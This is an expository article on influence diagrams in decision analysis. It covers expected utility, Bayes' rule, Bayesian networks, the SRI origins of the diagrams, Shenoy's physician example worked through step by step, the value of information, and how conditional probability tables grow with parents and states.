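# Influence diagrams in decision analysis and the cost of eliciting expert probabilities

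## Decisions under uncertainty and probabilities that come from judgement

An influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes and arrows show what a person can choose, what is uncertain, what she will know when she chooses, and what she values. Analysts at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California devised the diagrams in the 1970s, and the standard examples include whether to drill for oil and whether to treat a patient. A computer can work out the best choice from the numbers attached to the diagram, most of which are probabilities. Where nobody has counted enough cases to estimate a probability, an analyst has to ask experts for their judgement.

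Influence diagrams belong to decision analysis, which Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford University, named in 1966. A decision analyst separates a problem into alternatives, uncertainties and preferences, puts numbers on the uncertainties and preferences, and computes which alternative is best for the decision maker by her own standards. Companies in the oil and drug industries use the method for large investments. In *From the Guest Editor*, Horvitz (2005) repeats a common saying in the field that the work is more about producing insight than finding the top-scoring action.

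### Utility and expected utility

Utility is a number that measures how much a person wants an outcome. Suppose a woman leaving for work can carry an umbrella or leave it at home. For her, a dry day with free hands is the best outcome and getting soaked is the worst, so she assigns them utilities of 10 and 0. Carrying the umbrella falls somewhere in between, whether or not it rains. To find its utility, she looks for a gamble between the best and worst outcomes that she values equally. If that gamble has an 80% chance of the best outcome and a 20% chance of the worst, carrying the umbrella has a utility of 8. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions has such a scale and ranks gambles by their expected utility.

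Expected utility is the average of the utilities that an option could bring, each weighted by its probability. For an option $a$ and possible outcomes $x$,

$$EU(a)=\sum_x P(x\mid a)\,U(a,x).$$

Suppose the chance of rain is 30%. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Carrying it has an expected utility of 8, so she should carry it. The 30% estimate does not have to be very accurate, because carrying the umbrella is the better choice at any chance of rain above 20%.

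### Probability as a degree of belief

A weather service can base a 30% chance of rain on a long record of similar days, but no such record exists for whether a particular government will sign a particular treaty by June. Many important decisions depend on questions like the second, so decision analysts treat a probability as a person's degree of belief. This idea goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, and the statistician Leonard Savage built it into a theory of decision in the 1950s. Someone's degree of belief in rain is 0.3 if she is indifferent between winning a prize if it rains and winning the same prize if she draws a red ball from an urn with 30 red balls in 100. Two sensible people can hold different probabilities for the same event because they know different things. Shachter's *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams* shows this in its notation by giving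 every probability a symbol for the decision maker's background information, which covers her beliefs, biases and experience of life.

Probabilities that come from judgement must still obey the rules of probability. The conditional probability $P(A\mid B)$ is the probability of A for someone who has learned B. It equals the probability of both A and B divided by the probability of B. If snow falls on 20 of 100 winter mornings and the train runs late on 12 of those 20, the probability of a late train given snow is 12/20, or 60%, regardless of how often the train is late on the other 80 mornings.

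Bayes' rule turns a conditional probability round. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E,

$$P(H\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}.$$

Shenoy (2009), in *Decision Trees and Influence Diagrams*, describes a physician who must decide whether to treat a patient after seeing whether the patient has a certain symptom. A disease causes a pathological state, which causes the symptom. Of the patients she suspects of having the disease, 10% have it. The state occurs in 80% of those with the disease and 15% of those without it. The symptom occurs in 70% of those with the state and 20% of those without it.

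In a hypothetical group of 10,000 such patients, 1,000 have the disease. Of those, 800 have the pathological state, as do 1,350 of the other 9,000. Of these 2,150 patients with the state, 1,505 show the symptom, as do 1,570 of the 7,850 without it. So 3,075 patients have the symptom, and 1,505 of them, or 49%, have the pathological state. Observing the symptom therefore raises the probability of the pathological state from 21.5% to 49%, and the probability of the disease from 10% to 19.5%.

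Shenoy argues that people find it easier to judge how often a disease produces a symptom than how often someone with the symptom has the disease, because the first question runs from cause to effect. An analyst can ask the easier question and use Bayes' rule to compute the answer to the harder one.

The example also assumes conditional independence. A and B are conditionally independent given C if, for someone who already knows C, learning A gives no further information about B. Shachter's everyday example is share prices. Yesterday's price is a fair guide to tomorrow's, but in a simple model of the market it adds nothing for someone who knows today's. Shenoy assumes that the disease and the symptom are conditionally independent given the pathological state, so two numbers, 70% and 20%, are enough for the symptom. Without this assumption, the physician would need separate figures for patients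 with and without the disease.

New knowledge can also make independent events dependent. Shachter gives the example of a visitor who starts sneezing at a friend's house and fears she has a cold, until she notices scratches on the furniture. Colds and cat allergies are unrelated, but once she has sneezed, any sign of a cat makes a cold less likely.

### Bayesian networks and decision trees

A directed graph is a set of nodes joined by arrows, and it is acyclic if no path along the arrows leads back to its starting point. If an arrow runs from A to B, A is a parent of B and B a child of A. A Bayesian network is a directed acyclic graph whose nodes are uncertain quantities. Each node comes with a probability distribution for every combination of its parents' values, and the product of these gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

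$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_i P(x_i\mid \text{parents of } x_i).$$

The physician's network is a chain from disease to pathological state to symptom. The probability that a patient has all three is 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.056. Five probabilities specify the whole network, whereas specifying the eight possible combinations directly would take seven.

Most of the information in such a graph is in the missing arrows. As Shachter explains, a missing arrow means that two variables are conditionally independent whatever numbers are later attached, while an arrow that is present only allows for a dependence. Leaving one out by mistake can be expensive. For years the accepted model of competitive bidding, published in 1956, assumed without anyone noticing that a company which knows its own bid can learn nothing about the value of a contract from its rivals' bids. This is wrong because winning an auction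 is itself evidence of having bid too high. Oil companies overpaid by many millions of dollars for leases on the Gulf Coast before Capen, Clapp and Campbell found the error in 1971. Now that graphs are available, Shachter finds it disturbing that the error lasted so long.

An influence diagram is a Bayesian network with two further kinds of node, for choices and for what the decision maker values. Before influence diagrams, analysts drew decision trees, which show every possible course of events as a path from a root to a leaf. The tree branches wherever someone makes a choice or an uncertainty is resolved, and each leaf has a utility. The physician's tree branches on the symptom, then on treatment, then on the pathological state and the disease. Each of these four has two branches, so the tree has 16 paths.

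To solve a tree, the analyst works backwards from the leaves. At each uncertain branching she averages the utilities, weighted by probability, and at each choice she keeps the better branch. Howard Raiffa, who wrote an early textbook of the field, called this "averaging out and folding back". Shenoy's utilities run from 0 to 10. Leaving a patient with both the disease and the pathological state untreated has a utility of 0, while treating that patient or leaving a healthy one untreated has a utility of 10. For a patient with the symptom, treatment has an expected utility of 5.76 and no treatment 5.60. For a patient without it, the figures are 4.42 and 8.98. The best policy is therefore to treat every patient with the symptom and no others, which has an expected utility of 7.988.

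Trees are easy to understand, and Shenoy credits them with handling problems in which the options at one stage depend on what happened earlier. They have two serious drawbacks. The first is size, since a problem with 50 two-valued variables has $2^{50}$ paths, which is more than $10^{15}$. The second is that a tree follows the order in which the physician finds things out, so the symptom comes first, and the branches after it need the probability of the state given the symptom. The analyst was not given that probability, so she has to compute it, and others like it, before she can finish the tree.

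### Where influence diagrams came from

In 1973, a group at SRI was modelling political conflicts in the Persian Gulf to measure the value of the information collected by the US Defense Intelligence Agency. The region had too many possible scenarios for a conventional tree. In *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective*, Howard, Matheson and colleagues (2006) recall that they first thought of influence diagrams as a way to reach smaller trees that required fewer probability assessments. They found only later that the diagrams also helped analysts, experts and policy makers talk to one another.

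Miller (1974), in *Software Development for Decision Analysis*, reported on the first months of a $155,000 contract between SRI and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. Part of the work was on "coalescence", the merging of repeated parts of a tree. Miller wrote that without it, large problems would need a "prohibitive amount of probability encoding and processing". "Encoding" was SRI's word for getting probabilities from people. Miller cites an internal memorandum of October 1974 called "Coalescence and Influence Diagrams", so the name was in use by then. That is a little before the mid-1970s date that the inventors usually give, as Howard and Matheson (2005) do in *Influence Diagram Retrospective*.

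Miller, Merkhofer, Howard, Matheson and Rice described the method in a 1976 report under the same contract, *Development of Automated Aids for Decision Analysis*. Later authors more often cite Howard and Matheson's *Influence Diagrams* (2005), which began as a technical report in 1981 and was included in a collection in 1984. Howard and Matheson claimed that a computer could process the new diagrams and that people with no technical training could read them. The paper first appeared in a journal in 2005, when *Decision Analysis* reprinted it. Horvitz, who edited that issue, remarks that readers had until then needed varying amounts of effort to find a copy.

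Influence diagrams at first only described a problem, and analysts had to convert them into trees to solve it. Scott Olmsted removed that step in his 1983 Stanford thesis. *Evaluating Influence Diagrams* (Shachter, 1986) then gave an algorithm that finds the best policy directly from any well-formed diagram. It removes the nodes one at a time, reversing arrows with Bayes' rule where necessary, until only the expected utility of the best policy remains. The gain is modest on the physician's problem, where Shenoy counts 49 arithmetic operations, against 59 for an efficient solution by tree. More usefully, analysts can enter probabilities in the direction people find easiest to judge and let the computer reverse them as needed.

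Bayesian networks, which came to the attention of computer scientists in the 1980s, have since drawn far more research than influence diagrams. Judea Pearl, in *Influence Diagrams—Historical and Personal Perspectives* (2005), attributes this to influence diagrams having been introduced without a formal basis for tasks such as encoding independence and computing efficiently. Pearl is a founder of Bayesian networks and so not a neutral judge, but Shachter also concedes that influence diagrams are less popular.

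### Where the numbers come from

The five probabilities in Shenoy's physician example are invented. A real physician would have to look them up or judge them, and she might judge that 9% of the suspected patients have the disease when the truth is 10%. If only that figure changes, the recommendation switches from treating patients with the symptom to treating no one. Yet the mistake would lower her expected utility only slightly, from 7.988 to 7.94. The commuter with the umbrella could misjudge the chance of rain by a far wider margin and still make the right decision.

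Five numbers are also very few. Each further arrow into an uncertain node multiplies the number of probabilities that node needs, so a diagram that fits on one page can require more than any expert will have the patience to give. Drawing and reading the graph is easier than working out who will supply the numbers, how much effort it will take to get them, and how much an analyst can simplify before the decision gets worse.

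## What the nodes and arrows of an influence diagram say

The influence diagram for Shenoy's physician has five nodes. Three stand for things she may be uncertain about (the disease, the pathological state and the symptom), one for her decision whether to treat, and one for her utility. Arrows run from the disease to the pathological state, from the state to the symptom, and from the symptom to the decision. The disease, the state and the decision each have an arrow to the utility.

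### Nodes

A chance node, usually drawn as an oval, represents an uncertain quantity with a list of possible states, exactly one of which is true. A decision node is a rectangle whose states are the options open to the decision maker. A value node, often drawn as a diamond, represents the utility that she wants to maximise on average.

Every chance node has a conditional probability table, with one row for each combination of its parents' states. Shachter (2013), in *DAVID*, describes a Macintosh program from the 1980s for drawing and solving influence diagrams. His example is an oil wildcatter, who has to decide whether to drill in unproven ground. One chance node is the seismic structure of the rock, and its parent is the amount of oil:

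| Amount of oil | No structure | Open structure | Closed structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Wet | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Soaking | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

A deterministic node is a chance node whose parents fully determine its state. Analysts draw it as a double oval. In Shachter's example of a burglar alarm, the system works as long as the master control and at least one of two sensors work. Nobody has to estimate probabilities for such a node, because every entry in its table is 0 or 1. The alarm's owner may still be unsure whether it works, but only because she is unsure whether its parts work.

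A node needs a precise definition before anyone can give it a probability. *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (Heckerman and Shachter, 2013, first presented in 1994) describes how decision analysts check a definition with the clarity test. The analyst imagines a clairvoyant who can see the past, present and future, and asks whether the clairvoyant could name the node's true state. "Cardiovascular status" fails because it could mean blood pressure this week or chest pain during exercise in two years. An example of a definition that passes is the average diameter of a patient's major coronary arteries, measured by angiography a year from now.

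Whether something is a chance node or a decision node depends on whose problem the diagram represents. Treatment is a decision for a patient with a positive screening test. Shachter points out that it is someone else's choice when a health service is deciding whether to offer the test. Treatment is then a chance node, and the health service needs probabilities for what patients will do.

### Arrows

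An arrow into a chance node means that the probabilities of its states may depend on the state of the parent, which can be another chance node or a decision. In a diagram about smoking, an arrow might run from the smoking decision to lung cancer. In the physician's diagram, treatment changes only how good the outcome is. No arrow runs from treatment to the pathological state, because the patient already either has that state or does not when the physician chooses a treatment.

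An arrow into a decision node is informational, meaning that the decision maker will know the parent's state when she chooses. The physician will have seen the symptom, so an arrow runs from the symptom to the treatment decision. No arrow runs from the disease to the decision because she cannot observe the disease, even though it is a reason for treating. An influence diagram is not a flow chart, and everything in it can bear on which option is best. Shachter warns that people often ask what a decision "depends upon" and expect the arrows into it to give the full answer.

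An arrow into a value node means that the utility depends on the parent. The physician's utility has three parents with two states each, so she has to supply eight utilities. The symptom is not a parent because she cares about it only as evidence. If it were painful in itself, the diagram would need an arrow from the symptom to the value node.

### Missing arrows

The product formula for Bayesian networks also applies to influence diagrams, except that some parents may be decisions. For the physician, the product is P(disease) × P(state | disease) × P(symptom | state). Adding an arrow from the disease to the symptom would change the last factor to P(symptom | state, disease). If she filled the larger table with her old numbers, entering 70% in both rows with the state and 20% in both rows without it, her problem would not change. An unnecessary arrow adds work but causes no error. Leaving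 out a necessary arrow is worse, because no choice of numbers can then represent the missing dependence.

Two quantities joined by an arrow may still be unrelated when taken by themselves. Shachter describes a contest in which a player spins two coins and wins a prize if they match. Each coin has an arrow to the prize. If the coins are fair, seeing one leaves the chance of winning at 50%, while seeing both shows whether the player has won.

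An analyst can find the conditional independences in a graph by following the paths between nodes. Under a rule called d-separation, two nodes are conditionally independent if every path between them is closed, whatever the probabilities in the tables. On a chain such as disease, state, symptom, knowing the middle node closes the path. Knowing the common cause of two effects also closes the path between them. When two causes share an effect, the path between them is closed until the analyst learns about the effect or one of its consequences. For example, a cold and a cat allergy both cause sneezing, so learning that someone is sneezing opens the path between them.

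### Three rules

The *Handbook of Decision Analysis* gives three rules for influence diagrams: no loops, one value measure and no forgetting.

A loop is a path along the arrows that returns to its starting point. Shachter (2013), in *Intelligent Probabilistic Inference*, another paper from the 1980s, proves that a graph without loops, together with its tables, corresponds to exactly one joint distribution. With a loop, the tables may fit no joint distribution or more than one. Suppose Ann goes to a party if and only if Bob goes, and Bob goes if and only if Ann stays at home. No probabilities can satisfy both conditions. If instead each goes exactly when the other does, any probability that they both go will fit. Feedback, such as that between prices and the quantities people buy, needs separate nodes for successive periods, so that this month's price affects next month's quantity.

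An influence diagram requires everything the decision maker cares about to be measured on a single scale. If the diagram has several value nodes, the analyst adds their utilities together. A patient who cares about both length of life and freedom from pain therefore has to decide how much of one she would give up for the other. Otherwise, one policy could be best for long life and another for comfort, and the diagram would provide no way to choose between them.

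No forgetting means that at each decision, the decision maker remembers her earlier choices and everything she knew when she made them. Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy (2010), in *Modeling challenges with influence diagrams*, add that a path of arrows must run through all the decision nodes, which puts the decisions in a definite order. Analysts often leave out the arrows that no forgetting implies. If a doctor first decides on a biopsy and later on a drug, readers can assume that she knows about the biopsy when she prescribes the drug.

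The rule is unrealistic for some organisations. One doctor may order the biopsy and another may prescribe the drug without seeing the notes. Perfect memory also makes policies very large. Suppose someone sees a yes-or-no test result each month and then makes a yes-or-no choice. By the tenth choice, they will have seen ten results and made nine earlier choices, so a complete policy for that month has to cover $2^{19}$, or 524,288, possible histories. Lauritzen and Nilsson introduced limited memory influence diagrams in 2001 for problems in which the rule does not hold (Terho, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026, *An efficient mixed-integer linear programming formulation for solving influence diagrams*). In these diagrams, a decision maker knows only what the arrows into the decision show.

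### Relevance and causation

Arrows in an influence diagram often run from causes to effects, as the word "influence" suggests, because experts find probabilities easier to judge in that direction. The definition does not require this, and in *Intelligent Probabilistic Inference* Shachter writes that the arrows "do not represent causality". Howard came to prefer the word "relevance", because an arrow between two uncertain events means that knowledge of one is relevant to knowledge of the other. The *Handbook* reports that he calls a diagram with only uncertainties a "relevance diagram" and one that also has decisions and values a "decision diagram". Relevance works in both directions, so an analyst can reverse an arrow with Bayes' rule.

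The distinction matters when someone intervenes. In one of Shachter's examples, a vehicle needs a full tank to complete its mission, and a gauge shows whether the tank is full. An analyst could draw arrows from the tank to both the gauge and the mission, or draw one arrow from the gauge to the tank and another from the tank to the mission. Both graphs fit the same probabilities, and either works for someone who only reads the gauge. But if a mechanic pushes the needle to "full" by hand, only the first graph gives the right answer, because the second implies that moving the needle would fill the tank.

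An arrow out of a decision node needs more care than an arrow between two chance nodes because a decision is an intervention. Smokers get lung cancer more often than other people. This could be because smoking causes cancer, or because a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. A woman deciding whether to start smoking needs the probability that she would get cancer if she did. Under the genetic explanation, smoking would not raise that probability, so the proportion of smokers who get cancer is the right number for her table only if smoking is the cause.

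Even when its probabilities are correct, an ordinary influence diagram can mislead anyone who reads causes from it. Heckerman and Shachter give the example of a bet on a fair coin. If the diagram leaves out the coin, it needs no arrow from the bet (heads or tails) to winning, because the chance of winning is 50% either way, even though the bet determines whether the person wins on any particular toss.

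The opposite mistake is also possible. In another of their examples, smoking affects lung cancer, diet affects cardiovascular status, and a person's genes affect both conditions. If the analyst removes the genes from the diagram, they must add arrows that create a path from smoking to cardiovascular status, even though smoking does not affect it in the example.

Heckerman and Shachter address this problem by defining cause in terms of decisions. A set of variables causes an outcome if the decisions can change the outcome, but cannot change it once the states of those variables are given, and no smaller part of the set would do. In a causal influence diagram, the decisions cannot change any chance node once the states of its parents are given. What counts as a cause therefore depends on the choices available. In their example, a person's genes become a cause of her lung cancer only once she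 can choose a therapy that alters them. This result is odd philosophically, but the definition captures what a decision maker needs to know.

### The bidding error as a missing arrow

The mistake in competitive bidding concerned relevance without causation. A rival's bid is evidence of how much oil the rival's geologists think lies under the Gulf Coast, although it does not change how much is there. Friedman's 1956 model places the company's own bid between the contract's value and the rivals' bids. Capen, Clapp and Campbell's 1971 model puts the value in the middle instead. The bids are independent of one another for someone who knows the contract's value, but no bidder knows it, so every bid is evidence of that value.

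Suppose a tract is equally likely to have oil or not, and two companies each commission a survey that is right 80% of the time. A company with a favourable survey puts the chance of oil at 80%. If it then learns that its rival's survey was unfavourable, the two surveys cancel out and the chance falls to 50%. The 1956 model would wrongly leave it at 80%.

Now suppose that a company bids only after a favourable survey, and that a coin toss settles any tie. A company with a favourable survey wins every time the rival's survey is unfavourable, but only half the time when both are favourable. Of the tracts it wins, 73% have oil, so a company that pays a price based on 80% will lose money, a problem known as the winner's curse. Both companies did their surveys and arithmetic correctly, but each treated the other's bid as irrelevant.

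### Solving the physician's problem

The physician's eight utilities in Shenoy's example are as follows.

| | Disease and state | State only | Disease only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Do not treat | 0 | 2 | 1 | 10 |

A computer solves the diagram by removing nodes until only the value node is left. It uses four operations, each of which preserves the expected utility of the best policy.

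- **Removing a chance node.** If the node's only child is the value node, the computer averages the utilities over its states, weighted by probability. Its parents become parents of the value node.
- **Removing a decision node.** Once the utility depends only on the decision and on things the decision maker will know, the computer picks the option with the highest utility in each case and records it as the policy.
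- **Removing a barren node.** A chance or decision node with no children affects nothing that matters, so the computer deletes it, unless someone will observe it before a choice that still has to be made.
- **Reversing an arrow.** If a chance node still has an arrow to another chance node, the computer turns the arrow round with Bayes' rule.

To reverse an arrow from A to B, the computer first finds the overall probability of each state of B and then the probability of A given B. If A and B have other parents, each node inherits the other's. In one of Shachter's examples, risky behaviour affects whether a woman has HIV, and her test result depends on whether she is infected and on the type of test. Reversing the arrow from infection to result makes her behaviour a parent of the result and the type of test a parent of the infection. The type of test matters there because a positive result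 from a better test is stronger evidence of infection. The computer may reverse an arrow only if no other path leads from A to B, since the new arrow would otherwise complete a loop.

The order in which nodes are removed depends on what the physician knows when she makes the decision. She will have seen the symptom but not the disease or the pathological state, so those two must be removed before the decision, and the symptom last.

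The computer starts by reversing the arrow from the disease to the state. The probability of the state is 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 0.215. The probability of the disease is 0.080/0.215 = 0.372 for patients with the state, and 0.020/0.785 = 0.025 for the others. The disease now has no child except the value node, and the computer removes it by averaging. For treating a patient with the state, the average is 0.372 × 10 + 0.628 × 6 = 7.49. The other three averages follow in the same way:

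| | State present | State absent |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 7.49 | 4.10 |
| Do not treat | 1.26 | 9.77 |

The physician sees the symptom but not the pathological state, so the computer reverses the arrow from the state to the symptom. The symptom has a probability of 0.3075, and the state has a probability of 0.489 given the symptom and 0.093 without it. The computer then removes the state by averaging over it. For a patient with the symptom, this gives 0.489 × 7.49 + 0.511 × 4.10 = 5.76 for treatment and 5.60 for no treatment. For a patient without the symptom, the figures are 4.42 and 8.98. The decision tree produced the same four numbers.

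Removing the decision leaves 5.76 (treat) where the symptom is present and 8.98 (do not treat) where it is absent. Removing the symptom leaves the weighted average of these two values, which with unrounded figures is 0.3075 × 5.7593 + 0.6925 × 8.9776 = 7.988.

Shenoy criticises this method for wasted work, because each reversal divides by a probability that a later step multiplies back in. The division is needed only because an influence diagram must have a proper conditional distribution at every chance node, even partway through a solution.

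More recent methods avoid removing nodes. Terho and colleagues convert the diagram into an optimisation problem with a yes-or-no variable for each option in each situation the decision maker might face. The physician would have four of these variables, such as "treat if the symptom is present". A general-purpose solver looks for the best combination. An analyst can add a budget limit or ask for a policy that avoids the worst outcomes. The method does not assume perfect memory. Terho and colleagues' version is much faster than earlier ones on diagrams whose nodes have many states. With slower methods, analysts may have to merge states to get an answer, which can make the recommendation less accurate.

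### The value of information

If the physician had to choose before she could examine the patient, the arrow from the symptom to the decision would disappear. The symptom would then have no children, so the computer could delete it as a barren node, and nobody would need to supply its two probabilities. Always treating has an expected utility of 4.83. Never treating has an expected utility of 0.080 × 0 + 0.135 × 2 + 0.020 × 1 + 0.765 × 10 = 7.940, so she would treat no one. Seeing the symptom raises the expected utility by 0.048, from 7.940 to 7.988.

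This is very little. On a scale from 0 to 10, it equals raising the chance of the best outcome rather than the worst by about half a percentage point. The symptom changes what she does for 31% of patients, but for those patients the two options are almost equally good.

An analyst can find the value of any other information by adding an arrow and solving the diagram again. Shenoy's numbers give these results for the physician:

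| What she knows when she chooses | Expected utility | Gain over knowing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.940 | – |
| Symptom | 7.988 | 0.048 |
| Disease | 8.880 | 0.940 |
| Pathological state | 9.280 | 1.340 |
| State and disease | 9.420 | 1.480 |

A perfect test for the pathological state would be worth 28 times as much as seeing the symptom, and worth more than a perfect test for the disease. Real tests are imperfect, so the perfect test's value, 1.340, is an upper limit on the value of any test that gives information only about the state. If the utilities were in money, 1.340 would be the most she should pay for such a test.

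Shachter explains that information can never make a single decision maker's best policy worse, because she can ignore it. This does not hold for games. Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) note in *What You Earn from What You Learn* that a better memory can hurt in two-player games.

Berker and colleagues also ask how much information could be worth if the payoffs were not fixed in advance. For one choice between two options, with payoffs that are never negative, perfect information can at most double the expected payoff. A clairvoyant earns part of her total when she picks option A and the rest when she picks option B. Always picking A earns at least the first part, and always picking B earns at least the rest, so the better policy earns at least half the total. The physician's gain is far below this limit, since 9.420 is only 1.19 times 7.940. For larger decision trees, Berker and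 colleagues prove that finding the limit is NP-complete, so no known algorithm can do it in time that grows only as a power of the tree's size.

Some questions about information make sense only after the analyst redraws the diagram. Before choosing a treatment, a patient might want to know whether she will recover. The treatment affects her recovery, so an arrow from recovery to treatment would complete a loop. The analyst can instead use two chance nodes, one for whether she would recover with the treatment and one for whether she would recover without it. Her choice affects neither, so a clairvoyant could reveal both in advance. Recovery becomes a deterministic node. A diagram is in canonical form when every uncertainty affected by a decision is represented this way.

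### Comparison with decision trees

An influence diagram records the order of observation in informational arrows, separately from the probabilities. A tree mixes the two and also forces the analyst to make choices that have nothing to do with the problem. For example, the physician sees neither the disease nor the pathological state before she acts, so either could come first in the tree. Both orders give the same answer, but putting the state first takes less work. The branches for the disease are then the same whether or not the patient had the symptom, so the analyst can calculate them once and use them twice, whereas no branches repeat if the disease comes first. Shenoy complains that the analyst has to pick an order with little guidance. With an influence diagram, the analyst doesn't have to pick one until solving it.

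Trees are better for asymmetric problems, in which some events or choices arise only after certain others. The physician's problem is symmetric, because all 16 combinations of symptom, treatment, state and disease can occur. The oil wildcatter can order a seismic test, a cheaper experimental test or no test, and then drill or walk away. Her problem is asymmetric because she gets a report only if she orders a test, and finds out how much oil there was only if she drills.

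Suppose each test has three possible results and there are three possible amounts of oil. A tree that shows only what can happen has 28 paths, 24 with a test and 4 without. An influence diagram needs a fourth state for the report, "not available", which gives its nodes 3 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 72 combinations, most of them impossible or irrelevant. That is manageable here, but Shenoy calls influence diagrams awkward and inefficient for very asymmetric problems. Researchers have proposed several extensions for such problems since the early 1990s.

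Many analysts build the model as an influence diagram, reverse any arrows that conflict with the order of observation, and have a computer convert the result into a decision tree.

### Influence on artificial intelligence and medicine

When Pearl complained that the original influence diagrams lacked a formal basis, he was referring to four features that make graphs useful for reasoning: they store probabilities in separate pieces, people can build them systematically, they show independence explicitly, and computers can calculate with them efficiently. Bayesian networks had all four from the start because their inventors defined them that way.

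Bielza and colleagues add some history from Pearl's note. Researchers in artificial intelligence had little contact with decision analysts in the early 1980s and worked out d-separation and their own computational methods. The emphasis on judgement put off social scientists and econometricians, who kept to older diagrams whose numbers came from data.

Pearl's complaint is stronger about proofs and efficient methods than about the first of the four features. Shachter credits the 1976 SRI report and Howard and Matheson's paper with the first full description of how a directed graph splits a joint distribution into separate tables, so influence diagrams had that feature early. Shachter's algorithm did not appear until 1986. *Influence Diagrams for Statistical Modelling* (Smith, 1989) made Howard and Matheson's results about independence rigorous and extended them, but by then Pearl had published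 his own book on Bayesian networks.

Boutilier (2005), in *The Influence of Influence Diagrams on Artificial Intelligence*, takes a more favourable view than Pearl. He credits Howard and Matheson's paper with a substantial impact on the field, both as a model of decision making under uncertainty and in less direct ways that he considers just as important. The two accounts are largely compatible, since Pearl is concerned with automated reasoning and Boutilier also counts research on how machines should choose.

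Practitioners were divided too. According to Bielza and colleagues, the decision analyst Dennis Buede found influence diagrams almost as indispensable as his laptop. Pauker and Wong reported that the diagrams had spread slowly in medicine and that decision trees still dominated there, for reasons that remained unclear.

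## The conditional probability table and why it grows so fast

Bielza and colleagues regard drawing the graph of an influence diagram as hard work, but they think obtaining the probabilities is harder. The probabilities go into the conditional probability tables, and the physician's table for the symptom is about as small as one can be:

| Pathological state | Symptom present | Symptom absent |
|---|---|---|
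| Present | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Absent | 0.20 | 0.80 |

### Rows, entries and free numbers

Each row of the table gives the child's probability distribution for one combination of its parents' states, and each probability in a row is an entry. The symptom table has two rows and four entries. Only two of the entries are free, because each row adds up to one. If a physician puts the chance of the symptom at 70%, the chance of no symptom must be 30%. A node without parents has a single row.

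To fill a row, an analyst describes one combination of the parents' states and asks for the child's distribution. *Generating Conditional Probabilities for Bayesian Networks* gives the general form of this question. For the oil wildcatter's seismic table, the analyst might ask how likely each of the three rock structures would be if the ground were soaking with oil. That table has three rows, nine entries and six free numbers.

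If a child has $s_c$ states and its $n$ parents have $s_1,\dots,s_n$ states, the number of free numbers is

$$N=(s_1\times s_2\times\dots\times s_n)\times(s_c-1).$$

The first bracket gives the number of rows, and the second gives the number of free entries in each row. *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation* (Drury, Barons and Smith, 2025) uses this count, but some authors count every entry. For a three-state water level whose parents have three and four states, the textbook *Risk Assessment and Decision Analysis with Bayesian Networks* gives 36 entries, of which only 24 are free.

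### What makes a table grow

The formula gives these sizes for some typical tables:

| States of the child | Parents | Rows | Entries | Free numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 with 2 states each | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 10 with 2 states each | 1,024 | 2,048 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 2 with 3 states each | 9 | 27 | 18 |
| 3 | 3 with 3 states each | 27 | 81 | 54 |
| 3 | 4 with 3 states each | 81 | 243 | 162 |
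| 5 | 5 with 3 states each | 243 | 1,215 | 972 |

Adding parents enlarges the table the most. Each new yes-or-no parent doubles the table and each new three-state parent triples it, so the table grows exponentially with the number of parents. Wang and Druzdzel (2013), in *User Interface Tools for Navigation in Conditional Probability Tables and Elicitation*, a paper first presented in 2000, call ten parents "not uncommon" in Bayesian networks.

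Giving the existing parents more states also adds rows. Adding a third state to one yes-or-no parent makes the table 50% larger. Adding a third state to all ten parents would raise the number of rows from 1,024 to 59,049.

The analyst often chooses the number of states, because quantities such as temperature or cost have no natural categories and she has to divide them into intervals. Rohmer (2020), in *Uncertainties in conditional probability tables of discrete Bayesian Belief Networks*, warns that dividing a quantity into intervals can lose information, while finer intervals make the tables larger. He describes a comparison of three ways to choose the intervals, using data on chlorophyll in Finnish lakes. No method was best on every measure.

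*Approaches for Reducing Expert Burden in Bayesian Network Parameterization* (Blomaard, Nane and Hanea, 2025) describes a model of British pollinators for which ten experts supplied the probabilities. The researchers had planned to give the parent nodes more than two states, but cut them to two so that the experts could finish in time. The table for honey bee abundance, with disease, weather and environment as parents, then needed 16 numbers instead of the 54 it would have needed with three states for each parent.

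Extra states for the child itself enlarge the table less, because they lengthen each row without adding rows. Going from three states to five doubles the free numbers. But many children are also parents, so their extra states enlarge other tables too. Wang and Druzdzel describe a small version of a liver diagnosis network in which one node has six possible disorders and three yes-or-no parents, so its table has 8 × 5 = 40 free numbers. A seventh disorder would add eight more, as well as new rows in the table of every symptom that has this node as a parent.

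Parents that are decision nodes multiply the rows in the same way. In the last line of the table above, an example from Bielza and colleagues, the total cost of a patient's care depends on five treatment decisions with three options each. The experts have to say what each of the 243 combinations might cost, including those no doctor would choose. Arrows into a decision node add no probabilities, since it has no probability table.

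A deterministic node needs a rule but no probabilities, however many parents it has. If Shachter's burglar alarm has the master control and the two sensors as parents, its one-sentence rule fills all eight rows. The cost node would also be deterministic if every treatment had a fixed price. The analyst would then need 15 prices and a rule for adding them up instead of 972 probabilities.

### Where the graph saves work

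The physician's network needs five probabilities, while the full joint distribution needs seven. Adding an arrow from the disease to the symptom would raise the number needed for the symptom from two to four and the total to seven, so the network would need as many as the full joint distribution.

If $n$ yes-or-no nodes are ordered and each has an arrow to every later one, their tables need $1+2+4+\dots+2^{n-1}=2^n-1$ numbers, as many as the full joint distribution. Savings come only from missing arrows. A standard textbook example has a burglar alarm that an earthquake can also set off, and two neighbours who may telephone when they hear it. The lecture slides *Bayesian Networks* (2004) count 1 + 1 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 10 numbers for this network, against 31 for the joint distribution of its five yes-or-no quantities.

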